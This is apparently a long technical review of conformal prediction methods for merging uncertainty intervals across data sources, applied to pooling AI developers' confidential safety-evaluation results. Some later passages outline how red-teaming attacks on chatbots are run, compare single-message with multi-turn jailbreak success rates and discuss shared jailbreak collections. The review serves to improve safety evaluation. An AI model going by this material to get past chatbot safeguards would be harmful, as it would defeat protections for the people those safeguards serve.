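With six equal sources, the merged interval was 45% wider than the pooled one. To measure how much of this came from over-coverage, Spjuth and colleagues calculated an "Ideal NDCP" by shrinking the merged intervals until they covered exactly 95% of the test items, which requires knowing the true values. This reduced the width from 33.2 to 31.2, so over-coverage accounts for about a fifth of the extra width. Most of the rest probably comes from fitting each model to about 155 items instead of 927.

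The intervals widen as the number of sources grows, but Spjuth and colleagues kept the total at 927 items, so more sources meant fewer items in each. In practice, the intervals would not necessarily widen, because a developer who joins the pool brings additional data.

When the sources differed in size, the largest source's interval was narrower than the merged interval in all three cases. Its coverage was a little low, at 93.3% to 94.2%, but an outsider who knew which source was largest might still have preferred it. Spjuth and colleagues reply that the outsider would not know, because the sizes are secret. They suggest weighting the intervals by source size if the sources are willing to disclose it.

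### Why the single sources covered less than 95%

Even when the data were split randomly into equal parts, the intervals from single sources covered less than the guaranteed 95%, probably because of a software error. The shortfall was larger for smaller sources. Omitting the n+1 correction would produce this pattern, because the correction's effect is roughly proportional to 1/n.

We can check this explanation against the figures. Spjuth and colleagues do not report what share of each source's data they used for calibration, but Carlsson, one of the co-authors, had used 30% in *Aggregated Conformal Prediction*. Suppose each source did the same, and took the score in position 0.95n, rounded down, instead of 0.95(n+1), rounded up. The expected coverage would then be as follows:

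| Items in the source | Calibration items at 30% | Correct position | Position 0.95n, rounded down | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 155 | 46 | 95.7% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| about 232 | 70 | 95.8% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| about 463 | 139 | 95.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 927 (pooled) | 278 | 95.3% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

The same assumption reproduces the observed coverage at nominal levels of 90%, 85% and 80% to within about half a percentage point. Rounding in the wrong direction is therefore enough to explain the shortfall, but this explanation is inferred from the published results, and Spjuth and colleagues do not report it. Other errors, such as tuning the regression on the calibration items, might fit too.

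If this is right, the study merged intervals with true coverage of about 91% to 94% rather than 95%. For six equal sources, the average miss rate was 8.5%, so the theorem for median merging guarantees only about 83% coverage, although the merged intervals achieved 96.4%.

### Why merging raised the coverage

The dependence between the sources' misses explains most of the difference. The merged interval would have missed 8.5% of the test items if all six sources had missed the same ones, and at most 1.0% if they had missed independently. It missed 3.6%, so the sources often missed different items, but some items were hard for all of them.

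With the absolute error as the score, each source's interval is its prediction plus or minus a fixed half-width. For two sources, merging gives the average prediction plus or minus the average half-width. The average prediction is usually more accurate than a single model's because the models' errors partly cancel. But each half-width is based on a single model's errors, so the merged interval is wider than necessary for the averaged prediction.

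A rough model puts numbers on this. Suppose the prediction errors are normal with equal variance, and any two sources' errors have correlation ρ. Averaging K predictions then multiplies the standard deviation of the error by

√( (1 + (K−1)ρ) / K ).

If we treat the medians as averages and set ρ to 0.6, the model gives almost exactly the observed miss rates for equal sources:

| Sources | Average miss rate of a single source | Merged miss rate in the model | Merged miss rate observed | Model's merged miss rate if single sources missed 5% |
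|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% |

The last column suggests that merging correctly calibrated intervals would have given 97% to 98% coverage, rising with the number of sources. In the experiment, the individual sources became less reliable as they got smaller, which roughly cancelled the benefit of having more of them. This would explain why merged coverage stayed close to 96.5% throughout.

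We chose the correlation to fit the results, and it could be much higher for developers whose predictors all underestimate the harm from a new attack.

Gasparin and Ramdas expect the coverage of a majority vote to be closer to 1−α than to 1−2α when the intervals are exchangeable. Equal random parts of one data set produce exchangeable intervals, so the first arrangement in the concrete study was favourable. The intervals are not exchangeable if one source is larger than the others or has a different kind of data.

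### How different the sources really were

Spjuth and colleagues proposed NDCP for sources that may differ in number, size and distribution, but they varied size and distribution only in separate experiments. In the experiment with unequal sizes, the largest source was only about twice the size of the others. They tested nothing close to a pool in which one developer has 200 test items and unusual prompts while the others have 5,000 items each.

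The paper does not report how much strong concrete the skewed source received. The skew had the clearest effect with two sources, where the other source was left with too little strong concrete and covered only 87.9% of the test items. Merging raised coverage to 95.3%. This may be because the other source predicted too low a strength for strong concrete and the skewed source predicted too high a strength, so averaging cancelled some of the error. With four or six sources, only one had a surplus of strong concrete, so at least three of the four intervals, or five of the six, came from sources that still resembled the whole population fairly well.

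The sources also had more in common than developers with different chatbots would, because concrete strength depended on the ingredients in the same physical way in every source. The concrete data included no case as extreme as the earlier example in which the medians missed every answer from the third chatbot.

The test items came from the whole population, so the target was a mixture of all the sources in proportion to their sizes. Spjuth and colleagues do not report coverage separately for strong concrete or for items like those of a particular source, and it could be much lower than the average. For example, if strong concrete made up a tenth of the test items, intervals with 95.3% coverage overall could miss the true value for 47% of the strong concrete items.

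The claim of conservative validity is therefore based on average coverage in 100 repetitions, all of which reuse the same set of roughly 1,030 items. The experiments had at most six sources, and the differences between sources were fairly small.

### Combining predictions before calibration

Spjuth later worked on a method that does have a proof. Norinder, Spjuth and Svensson (2021) write in *Synergy conformal prediction applied to large-scale bioactivity datasets and in federated learning* that earlier work had merged predictions from undisclosed data "but without producing valid results". They cite the 2019 NDCP study for this, although they describe it as averaging p-values. Their wording is much more cautious than "conservatively valid".

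The alternative is synergy conformal prediction, which Gauraha and Spjuth (2021), in *Synergy Conformal Prediction*, introduced for outcomes that fall into categories. NDCP calibrates each source separately and then merges the results. The synergy method merges first and calibrates once:

1. Set aside one calibration set that all the sources share.
2. Have each source fit a model to its own private training data.
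3. For every calibration item and every new item, have each source send the score its model gives, such as the estimated probability of each label.
4. Average the scores across the sources and run ordinary split conformal prediction on the averages.

The average of several fixed models is itself a fixed model, so the procedure is split conformal prediction with that average as its predictor. It has the full 1−α guarantee if the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable.

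This guarantee also holds when the sources' training sets differ in size or distribution. A source with poor or unusual data can make the averaged model worse and the intervals wider, but it cannot reduce their coverage below 1−α. The target population is the one from which the shared calibration set comes.

Gauraha and Spjuth extend the method to numerical outcomes in *Synergy Conformal Prediction for Regression*. Their printed algorithm differs slightly from their proof. The algorithm centres the interval on the average prediction but takes the half-width from the average of the models' absolute errors, whereas the proof uses the absolute error of the average prediction. For example, if the true value is 30 and two models predict 25 and 39, their absolute errors average 7, but their average prediction of 32 is off by only 2. The average of the absolute errors can never be smaller than the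 absolute error of the average prediction, so the printed algorithm is still conservatively valid, but its intervals may be wider than necessary. Median merging over-covers for much the same reason.

The experiments used ten data sets, including the concrete data, with outcomes scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the training data split at random into three equal parts. The nominal level was 90%. With a nonlinear support vector regression, the synergy intervals for concrete had a width of 0.325, compared with 0.356 for the best single source and 0.275 for a model fitted to all the training data. The synergy intervals were narrower than those from the best single source on nine of the ten data sets and equally wide on the tenth.

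On the concrete data, the synergy intervals were 18% wider than the pooled ones. In the 2019 study, median merging at the same nominal level produced intervals that were 21% wider than pooled intervals when there were two sources and 42% wider when there were four. The comparison is approximate because the studies divided the data differently and the synergy sources shared a calibration set of 248 items.

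Gauraha and Spjuth also tried as many as 20 sources, many more than in the NDCP studies. On a data set of house prices with 282 training items, the widths were as follows:

| Sources | Best single source | Synergy | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.249 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.322 | 0.278 | 0.219 |
| 11 | 0.397 | 0.317 | 0.219 |
| 20 | 0.428 | 0.351 | 0.219 |

With 20 sources, each model had only about 14 items to learn from. The synergy intervals were then 60% wider than the pooled ones, but still narrower than those of any single source.

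The results for categories were less consistent. Gauraha and Spjuth offer a proof that synergy is more informative than each single source, but their experiments contradict it. Measured by observed fuzziness, synergy equalled or beat the best of three sources on seven of ten data sets with a linear model and on six with a nonlinear one. It sometimes did much worse than pooling the training data. On the spam data, the nonlinear model had a fuzziness of 0.385 with synergy and 0.028 with pooling. Synergy was well calibrated, however. With small random forests on the spam data, its error rates stayed close to the permitted ones, while those of cross-conformal prediction did not.

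Norinder and colleagues tested the method on 22 much larger data sets about the biological activity of chemical compounds, some with more than 300,000 compounds. All the methods they compared had valid error rates. Dividing the training data among ten sources generally gave less informative predictions than dividing it among five. With five sources, the combined model was better than the average single-source model.

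All these experiments divided the training data at random, so the sources had the same distribution. The proof also covers sources with different distributions, but the experiments do not show how much wider the intervals would be for such sources.

Gauraha and Spjuth regard the shared calibration set as the method's main drawback. Developers who refuse to disclose their test results could not contribute some of them to it. A regulator could instead write its own prompts, run them on the chatbot it cares about and grade the answers. The developers would receive the prompts and return predicted harm scores. The regulator should keep its grades secret until the predictions arrive, because a developer who fitted its model to them would break the guarantee. With 19 or more graded prompts, the regulator could calculate a finite 95% interval by itself, and the developers' predictions would only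 narrow it.

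## Experiments on methods designed for differing sources

Random splits of one data set cannot show what happens when developers' populations differ. In four other sets of experiments, the sources differ by design. All four use a nominal level of 90%, but their coverage targets differ. Yang and Jin aim for coverage for every source at once, Liu and colleagues and Vejling and colleagues for one chosen source, and Hore and colleagues for a new population with a different mix of inputs.

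### One set that covers every source

The union of the sources' intervals has proven coverage for items from any of the sources, so experiments are mainly useful for showing how wide it gets. Yang and Jin simulated three sources with 2,000 items each, about 250 of them for calibration, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The inputs had the same distribution in every source, but the outcomes for the same input differed by source, roughly as if three developers sent similar prompts to three different chatbots.

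Intervals calibrated on one source missed far more than 10% of the other sources' items, and coverage fell further as the simulated sources became more different. The union covered at least 90% of every source's items, and usually more. The learned score brought coverage for the worst source down to about 90%. Its sets were 34% smaller than the union's when the outcome was one of six labels, and its intervals were 22% narrower when the outcome was a number. A combiner that can only take the union would therefore produce sets about 52% larger or intervals about 28% wider than the learned score's.

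Basing the learned score on the true outcome distributions instead of estimates made little difference with six labels, but it made the intervals moderately narrower with numerical outcomes.

Yang and Jin then used three real data sets, with 100 random splits of each:

| Data | Sources | Intervals or sets from one source | Plain union | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images with 62 types of land use | 6 world regions | below 90% in the worst region | above 90%, large sets | about 90%, smaller than some single-source sets |
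| Satellite images with a wealth index | urban and rural areas | as low as about 60% | above 90%, wide | about 90%, clearly narrower than the union |
| Survey of medical service use | white and non-white people | too low when calibrated on non-white people, about 90% but very wide when calibrated on white people | above 90%, wide | about 90%, narrower than either single source |

In the survey, outcomes for white people had a longer tail, so intervals wide enough for them also covered the other group. Similarly, the interval from the developer with the largest errors could cover every developer's items, but an outsider wouldn't know which developer that was.

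Sources with more data did not produce intervals that transferred better. The wealth data had 4,871 rural locations and 2,664 urban ones, yet calibrating on the rural ones gave short intervals with low coverage. With the land-use images, calibrating on Europe or the Americas, which had the most data, gave worse coverage in the worst region than calibrating on the tiny "Other" region. Yang and Jin suggest that a model with plenty of data produces small prediction sets that suit its own region, while a model with little data is so inaccurate that its sets have to be large. A large developer's narrow interval may likewise be unreliable for other developers' chatbots.

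Of the data used in these experiments, the land-use images most closely resemble test sets from developers that differ greatly in both size and distribution. The Americas supplied 39% of the 52,531 training images, Oceania 2.2% and "Other" 0.05%, or about 26 images. If "Other" had the same share of the remaining data, it had about 16 images for calibration and 22 for testing in each split. One additional miss would then lower its observed coverage by 4.5 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about coverage for the smallest source, and the coverage claim there has to rest mostly on the proof.

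Yang and Jin do not test a single cutoff computed from pooled calibration scores in their main experiments. Because Oceania and "Other" together make up 2.3% of the images, such a cutoff could miss every image from both regions and still cover 90% of images overall.

### Pooling when one site is the target

Liu and colleagues had tested pooling two years earlier, in a simulation with five sites. One site was the target, and about half of the outcomes at every site were missing. In some runs the outcomes at the other four sites were higher than at the target by 7 or 20 units. The best possible 90% interval had a width of 3.29. With 1,000 items per site, the same distribution of inputs everywhere and the absolute error as the score, the average results over 500 runs were as follows:

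| Difference in outcomes | Target site's data only | Pooled data | Weighted average of the sites' cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1%, width 3.32 | 90.0%, width 3.30 | 90.0%, width 3.31 |
| 7 units | 90.0%, width 3.31 | 100%, width 11.19 | 90.0%, width 3.30 |
| 20 units | 90.1%, width 3.32 | 100%, width 31.95 | 89.9%, width 3.30 |

Pooled intervals appear to cover the target here, but they are much wider than necessary. The coverage is surprising, since a pooled cutoff can easily fail to cover a minority source. A rough calculation suggests why it did not fail. If the other four sites are 20 units higher than the target, a predictor fitted to all five would be about 16 units too high for the target and about 4 units too low for the others. A fifth of the errors would then be close to 16, so the 90th percentile would be about 16 and the interval width about 32, as observed. For a difference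 of 7 units, the same calculation gives a width of 11.2.

An interval of ±16 around a prediction that is 16 units too high would cover only about half of the target's outcomes. The reported coverage was 100%, so the test intervals must have had a much better center, probably a prediction fitted to the target site. A combiner that also used the pooled predictor for the center could produce equally wide intervals with about 50% coverage.

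The weighted average of cutoffs did about as well as the target's own data, and its main benefit was that coverage varied less across runs. With 300 items per site and no difference in outcomes, the standard deviation of coverage was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the target's data alone. With 3,000 items the figures were 1.2 and 1.5, so a target developer with a large test set would gain little from the other developers' data.

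The simulated difference in outcomes was also easy to handle, because adding 20 units to every outcome at a site changes the predictions but not the errors around them, provided that each site fits its own predictor. Even a plain average of the five cutoffs gave 90.0% coverage with a width of 3.31. The results would probably be worse if outcomes were harder to predict at one site than at another, as harm scores might be for one chatbot than for another.

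Liu and colleagues also varied the inputs. In the "weakly heterogeneous" runs, one of the four other sites had the same inputs as the target, and in the "strongly heterogeneous" runs none did. The plain average became more biased as the inputs diverged, while the adaptive weights kept coverage near 90%. With strongly different inputs, a 20-unit difference in outcomes and 3,000 items per site, the pooled intervals were on average five times as wide as the adaptively weighted ones. But pooling covered less than 90% when Liu and colleagues divided each error by an estimate of its typical size, so whether pooling over-covers or under-covers can depend on the choice of score.

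They then applied the method to 3,457 heart operations on children in four regions of the United States. For one patient, the 80% interval for the length of the hospital stay was more than 30 days shorter than the interval based only on data from the patient's region. Pooling gave similar intervals to the adaptive method, so the regions may not have differed much. The intervals were for the 752 lengths of stay missing from the data, so nobody can check their coverage.

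### Borrowing from ten other agents

Vejling and colleagues compared their personalised method with simpler ones on nine data sets. Each of the 11 agents had 50 items for training and 100 for calibration. The target was always the first agent's population, and the agents differed only in their inputs.

The table below gives the results for the concrete data, which Spjuth and colleagues also used for median merging. The last two columns give results for a stricter version of each method, intended to reach 90% coverage for at least 90% of calibration sets.

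| Method | Average coverage | Width | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's data only | 89.7% | 20.8 | 86.4% | 26.0 |
| Quantile of quantiles | 84.2% | 15.1 | 7.6% | 16.8 |
| Reweighted scores | 89.9% | 20.7 | 74.6% | 21.9 |
| Personalised method | 90.8% | 21.4 | 91.0% | 24.3 |
| One-shot personalised method | 89.4% | 19.7 | 77.2% | 22.1 |

The quantile of quantiles has no guarantee here, because the agents' scores have different distributions. Its intervals were 29% narrower than the personalised method's, but its average coverage was below the 90% target on eight of the nine data sets. On the concrete data, the stricter version reached 90% coverage for only 7.6% of calibration sets.

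Reweighting did much better on average. Its coverage was below 90% on six data sets, but by less than one percentage point on five of them. On the sixth, a set of corrupted photographs, coverage was 85.2%. The most likely cause is that density ratios are hard to estimate for images, as they are for prompts.

The personalised method had average coverage between 90.3% and 92.0% on all nine data sets. The stricter version missed its goal on two of them, where 85.6% and 88.4% of calibration sets reached 90% coverage. On the photographs, the valid sets were of little use because they contained about nine of the ten possible labels.

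On the eight data sets where the rounding allows a comparison, the personalised intervals were on average 1% to 8% wider than those from the first agent's own data. Adding data from the ten other agents mainly made coverage depend less on which calibration set was drawn. On the concrete data, coverage for a given set typically differed from 90% by 1.9 percentage points with the personalised method and 2.7 points with local data. Under the stricter requirement, the personalised intervals were also 6% narrower.

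Small differences in the table are weak evidence about the methods. Local calibration with 100 exchangeable items should cover 90.1% on average, but it covered between 89.2% and 89.8% on all nine data sets. This shortfall is too consistent to be chance over 500 repetitions and suggests a small departure from the standard procedure. A half-point shortfall in another method could have the same cause.

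### Using the source with the most similar inputs

Hore and colleagues simulated ten sources with 5,000 items each, centered on different parts of a five-dimensional space. They shifted the test population so that no mixture of the sources matched it, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Their method, which uses the interval of the source with the most similar data, kept coverage close to 90%. Merging the ten local intervals by taking the largest or the average p-value gave coverage close to 100% and much wider intervals.

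This comparison puts the union at a disadvantage. A local interval becomes very wide, or even infinite, if its source has few items near the new one, and the union always includes the widest interval. The union might have done better with ordinary split conformal intervals.

In a second experiment, Hore and colleagues varied the distance between the sources. With ten identical sources, coverage rose above 90% as the test population moved away from them, probably because no source had much data near it. When the sources were further apart, coverage stayed near 90% and the intervals were shorter.

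They also used two of the data sets from Yang and Jin's study. On the land-use images, with five regions and no "Other", the sets had 88.6% coverage and a median size of about seven of the 62 labels. Coverage was at or near 90% in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe. On the survey of medical services, results for the three yearly panels were as follows:

| Panel | Coverage, white | Coverage, non-white | Width, white | Width, non-white |
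|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 88.3% | 90.7% | 3.04 | 2.72 |
| 20 | 88.2% | 90.1% | 3.05 | 2.71 |
| 21 | 88.1% | 90.8% | 3.05 | 2.71 |

The shortfall for white people is under two percentage points and is barely visible in the overall coverage of 89.4% to 89.8%. The method assumes that outcomes do not differ between the two groups for people with the same recorded characteristics. If they do differ somewhat, no choice between the two sources will correct the shortfall. Yang and Jin's learned score does not need this assumption, and it kept coverage near 90% in both groups.

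The widths from these two studies are not comparable, even for the same survey. Hore and colleagues kept only the continuous inputs, while Yang and Jin used 139 inputs of all kinds, and the two studies also transformed the data differently.

### Whether differences between sources help or hurt

Sources that are further apart make the problem harder in Yang and Jin's simulations but easier in those of Hore and colleagues, because the sources differ in different ways. In Yang and Jin's simulations, the same input leads to different outcomes in different sources, so a set that is valid for every source has to include several answers. In those of Hore and colleagues, only the inputs differ, so sources that are further apart cover more of the input space together.

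Developers are in the favorable position if they test the same open-weight chatbot with different collections of prompts and grade responses the same way, and in the unfavorable one if they test different chatbots.

Across the four studies, methods that ignored differences between sources lost the most coverage. The loss was about 30 percentage points for intervals carried over from one source to another and up to 6 points for the quantile of quantiles. Methods that adjust for differences in inputs usually came within two points of 90%, and the main exception was reweighting on the photographs. The union's coverage never fell below the target, as its proof guarantees, but it also added the most width.

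How much width valid coverage adds depends on the target. The personalised method adds only a few percent because it has to cover one population, which has labeled data of its own. The union has to cover all of the populations with no information about which one an item came from. Because the targets differ, these percentages don't show that the personalised method is more efficient.

### What carries over to safety evaluation

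These experiments use between two and eleven sources, which is realistic for a pool of AI developers. The calibration sets of 100 to 250 items in two of the simulations are also realistic. None of the experiments tests a new source whose outcomes follow a different pattern, so they offer no evidence about a developer outside the pool.

Yang and Jin's simulations are the best evidence for cases where developers test different chatbots. But developers who release only intervals would have to use the plain union, without the 22% and 34% reductions from the learned score.

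The methods that compare inputs also need a numerical description of each item. Both studies of land-use images reduced each image to 16 numbers. A similar summary of a prompt could record its topic and style but miss the change in wording that gets it past a chatbot's safeguards.

Graded harm scores are fairly similar to the outcomes in these experiments. A 0-to-100 scale resembles the wealth index, and a five-point scale resembles the six labels in the simulation. The methods are much less promising for pass/fail results. If three chatbots again fail on 2%, 5% and 20% of prompts, and nobody can predict which prompts each will fail, the third developer's 90% set must contain both outcomes. The union of the developers' sets is then "pass or fail" for every prompt. A learned score cannot fix this, because "pass" alone covers only 80% of the third chatbot's answers.

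Rare failures cause the opposite problem, because predicting only "pass" would cover almost every answer and all the methods would look excellent without detecting a single failure. These experiments measure coverage over all of a source's items, or over everyone in a demographic group, rather than over the rare items with extreme outcomes. They also test intervals for the next outcome, so they provide no evidence about intervals for a pooled failure rate.

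## Evidence from how AI safety evaluations are run and reported

The experiments on merging used simulated data or public data sets that researchers had split themselves. Published accounts of how AI developers arrange confidential tests and share safety information do not mention a conformal interval pooled from several developers' results. Many evaluations have no interval at all. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* describes a review in which only 16% of benchmarks included a measure of uncertainty or a statistical test.

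*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly gets a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. This matches the Wilson interval. Hoeffding's inequality would give a wider interval, from 69% to 97%.

ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect on a different set of similar questions. That range is a prediction interval, which has to be wider than a confidence interval because the second set has sampling error of its own. The score on a second set of 100 questions would fall inside a 95% confidence interval from the first set only about five times in six.

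The closest practice to pooling private results is testing one organisation's private model on another's private data. Hospitals have used a version of this for some years, evaluating models on patient records that never leave the hospital. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the MedPerf platform can now also hide the model's code from the hospitals. In August 2026, several organisations announced a similar arrangement for testing a chatbot's safety.

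### The double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's pilot, which was meant to keep test prompts out of future training data without making Google hand over its model. The partners were OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software; AVERI, an institute for independent AI auditing; MLCommons, which produces benchmarks; and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

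OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two runs testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested the model on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore institute then used its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and AVERI staff graded the outputs. The Singapore prompts tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The technical report gives no failure rates, prompt counts or intervals, so the pilot is evidence that confidential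 testing can work, but it provides no evidence about the coverage of any interval.

The tests ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the company that operates the machine. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. One party rents the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privileges.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties check that this is the software they agreed on.
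3. Each party uploads its private material and its code, and each approves the other's code. A party may black out parts of its code if an automatic check shows that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever the parties agreed should receive it.

This protects both sides as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the services that signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of the code that ran the model used proprietary components that AVERI could not fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. For now, an evaluator still has to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to work on them.

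The pilot nevertheless clearly improved on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology data set. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that the evaluation itself took less than two hours. Trask and colleagues say that their own system adds less than 5% to the computing required, and that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

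### Pooling scores inside an enclave

With several developers, an enclave could remove the need to merge intervals. Trask and colleagues explain the principle with the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires upload their balances to an enclave running a program that both have read, and the program outputs only the answer.

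Developers could upload their calibration scores in the same way. The program would sort the scores, use the agreed weights to find one cutoff, and delete everything else. This is federated conformal prediction without a combiner who sees the scores. For an average failure rate, the program could use every developer's observed rate and sample size without publishing them. Those figures are enough to compute the narrower interval that independent samples allow.

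An enclave hides the inputs, but the output can still reveal them. If two developers publish the midpoint of an interval for their equally weighted average failure rate, each can double it and subtract its own rate to recover the other's. The developers still have to choose a target, since even with an enclave, a cutoff weighted by test-set size can miss every answer from a small developer's chatbot.

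The enclave could also run the tests, as it did in the pilot. Suppose an evaluator draws 2,000 hidden prompts at random from a stated population and runs all of them on three developers' chatbots. For each prompt, the program calculates the weighted share of chatbots that fail, which is a number between 0 and 1. The 2,000 numbers are independent even though the chatbots' failures on any one prompt are not. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives a 95% interval for the weighted average failure rate with a half-width of

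√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 0.030.

Averaging the endpoints of three separate intervals would give 0.035. The improvement in width is modest, but every chatbot is now tested on the same prompts and scored by the same grader, and no developer can invent its results.

### Cross-testing, shared jailbreaks and sequestered data

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's models. This kind of exchange can separate the difficulty of a test from the safety of a model. Suppose company A's model fails 4% of the time on A's test and company B's model fails 8% of the time, while on B's stricter test the rates are 12% and 24%. If each company had tested only its own model, the results would be 4% and 24%, and B's model would seem to fail six times as often as A's, when it fails only twice as often on either test. An interval pooled from the two companies' results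 on their own models would mix test difficulty with model safety, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

Trask and colleagues point out that cross-testing a model through its owner's ordinary interface reveals the prompts to the owner in plain text. Even if the owner promises not to record them, they may accidentally leak into training data.

Developers also share attacks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Progress Update* confirms that members have shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks, but mentions no pooled scores or intervals. Sharing attacks probably makes chatbots safer, but it complicates calibration. If a developer trains its chatbot to refuse the shared jailbreaks and then tests it on them, those prompts are easier to refuse than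 the attacks users invent later.

NIST is taking a more centralised approach. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which developers voluntarily submit models for testing on data they cannot see. Outside experts can contribute data sets and tasks, and the same evaluation criteria apply to all models. NIST would hold all the results, so it could calculate one interval directly.

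However, the programme starts with models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it does not yet measure how often chatbots give harmful answers. NIST warns against assuming that early results predict performance in all real-world applications. Participation is voluntary, so the results may not apply to developers that do not take part.

### Where real tests depart from the assumptions

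A failure rate depends on how hard the attacker tries. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares single-message attacks with attacks that unfold over a conversation. Their success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. If one developer reports the single-message rate and another the conversation rate, both intervals can be valid, but their average doesn't measure the success rate of any defined attack. The number of attempts also matters. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%.

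Red-teamers normally adapt their prompts as they go, so the prompts are not a random sample. One remedy is to treat the whole attack as the test item:

1. Draw 500 harmful goals at random from a stated population.
2. Let the attacker make up to 20 attempts at each goal, adapting freely.
3. Record whether any attempt at that goal succeeded.

The 500 results are then a random sample for estimating the failure rate under this attack, as long as the attacker carries nothing over from one goal to the next. If the attacker learns from earlier goals, later results come from a stronger attack, and it is no longer clear which failure rate the usual interval estimates.

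Graders also make errors. MLCommons warns that automatic grading adds noise to AILuminate results. Suppose a grader misses 10% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% would then have an expected measured rate of 3.8%. With 50,000 prompts, Hoeffding's 95% interval extends only 0.6 points on each side, so it would almost certainly miss the true rate. More prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. People can estimate the two error rates by checking a random sample of grades, but the final interval has to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

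Reused prompts cause a similar problem. Trask and colleagues cite work that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. If a chatbot has learned to refuse 30% of the test prompts and fails on 10% of new ones, its measured failure rate will be about 7%. With 10,000 prompts, the interval runs from roughly 5.6% to 8.4%, which excludes the 10% failure rate on new prompts. A reserve set like the one in the pilot avoids this as long as it stays secret.

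Developers also change their models after testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers get early versions of models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Testing these versions helps find dangerous capabilities, but an interval calibrated on an early version is not guaranteed to be valid for the released one. Each developer would have to state which version its interval applies to and recalibrate after an update. The combiner would have to drop or flag any interval whose model is no longer in use.

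### When a developer reports a false interval

A dishonest developer can make the union of the reported intervals uninformative by reporting 0 to 100 as its interval for a harm score on a 100-point scale. Median merging, which takes the median of the lower endpoints and the median of the upper endpoints, is more resistant. With five developers, one false report cannot move either median outside the range of the corresponding honest endpoints.

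A false narrow interval is more dangerous because it makes the result look safer. In the example with three failure rates, the third developer's honest interval is 19.3% to 20.7%. If it reports 1% to 2% instead, the averaged interval becomes 1.5% to 4.7%, although the true average is still 9%. For harm scores, a false narrow interval leaves the union valid for the other developers' chatbots, but coverage for the misreporting developer's chatbot can fall to zero. If that chatbot produces a fifth of all answers, the guaranteed coverage for the mixture falls from 95% to 76%.

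No merging rule can fix this when the chatbots differ, because the honest developers have no information about the dishonest one's failures. The outsider needs its own check. It could run 50 random prompts from the stated population and question any claimed failure rate of up to 2% if it finds four or more failures. An honest developer with a rate of 2% would fail this check 1.8% of the time. A developer whose true rate is 20% would fail it 99.4% of the time, but one whose true rate is 5% would fail it only 24% of the time, so a check this small reliably catches only large understatements.

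Researchers have done more work on false reports in federated conformal prediction, where a server sets one cutoff from all participants' scores. They call participants that may send arbitrary data "Byzantine". If a share m of the scores are false zeros, a share α of all scores (the target miss rate) still lies above the cutoff, but all of these are honest, so the miss rate for honest participants rises to about α/(1−m). With 40% false scores and a 90% coverage target, their coverage should fall to about 83%.

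Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed almost exactly this in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*. When 40% of participants were malicious, coverage on five image and medical data sets fell to between 80.5% and 83.7%. When the attack instead raised the cutoff, the prediction sets contained every possible label.

Their defence works as follows:

1. Each participant sends a histogram of its scores.
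2. The server measures the distance between every pair of histograms.
3. It gives each participant a suspicion score, which is the average distance to its nearest neighbours.
4. It discards the most suspicious participants and calculates the cutoff from the rest.

Coverage under the first attack returned to between 89.7% and 90.3%. It stayed between 89.5% and 91.3% on four data sets when the participants had very different mixes of labels. The server must have the true size of every test set, and most participants must be honest.

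The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. Suppose five developers have 5,000 items each, one developer is dishonest, and the histograms have ten bins. At 95% confidence, the printed bound subtracts about 84 percentage points from the guaranteed coverage, even if all the honest developers have the same distribution. Reducing that loss to one point would take about 35 million items per developer. A second penalty grows with the differences between honest developers. If their histograms differ by up to 0.1 in total, it subtracts another 13 points.

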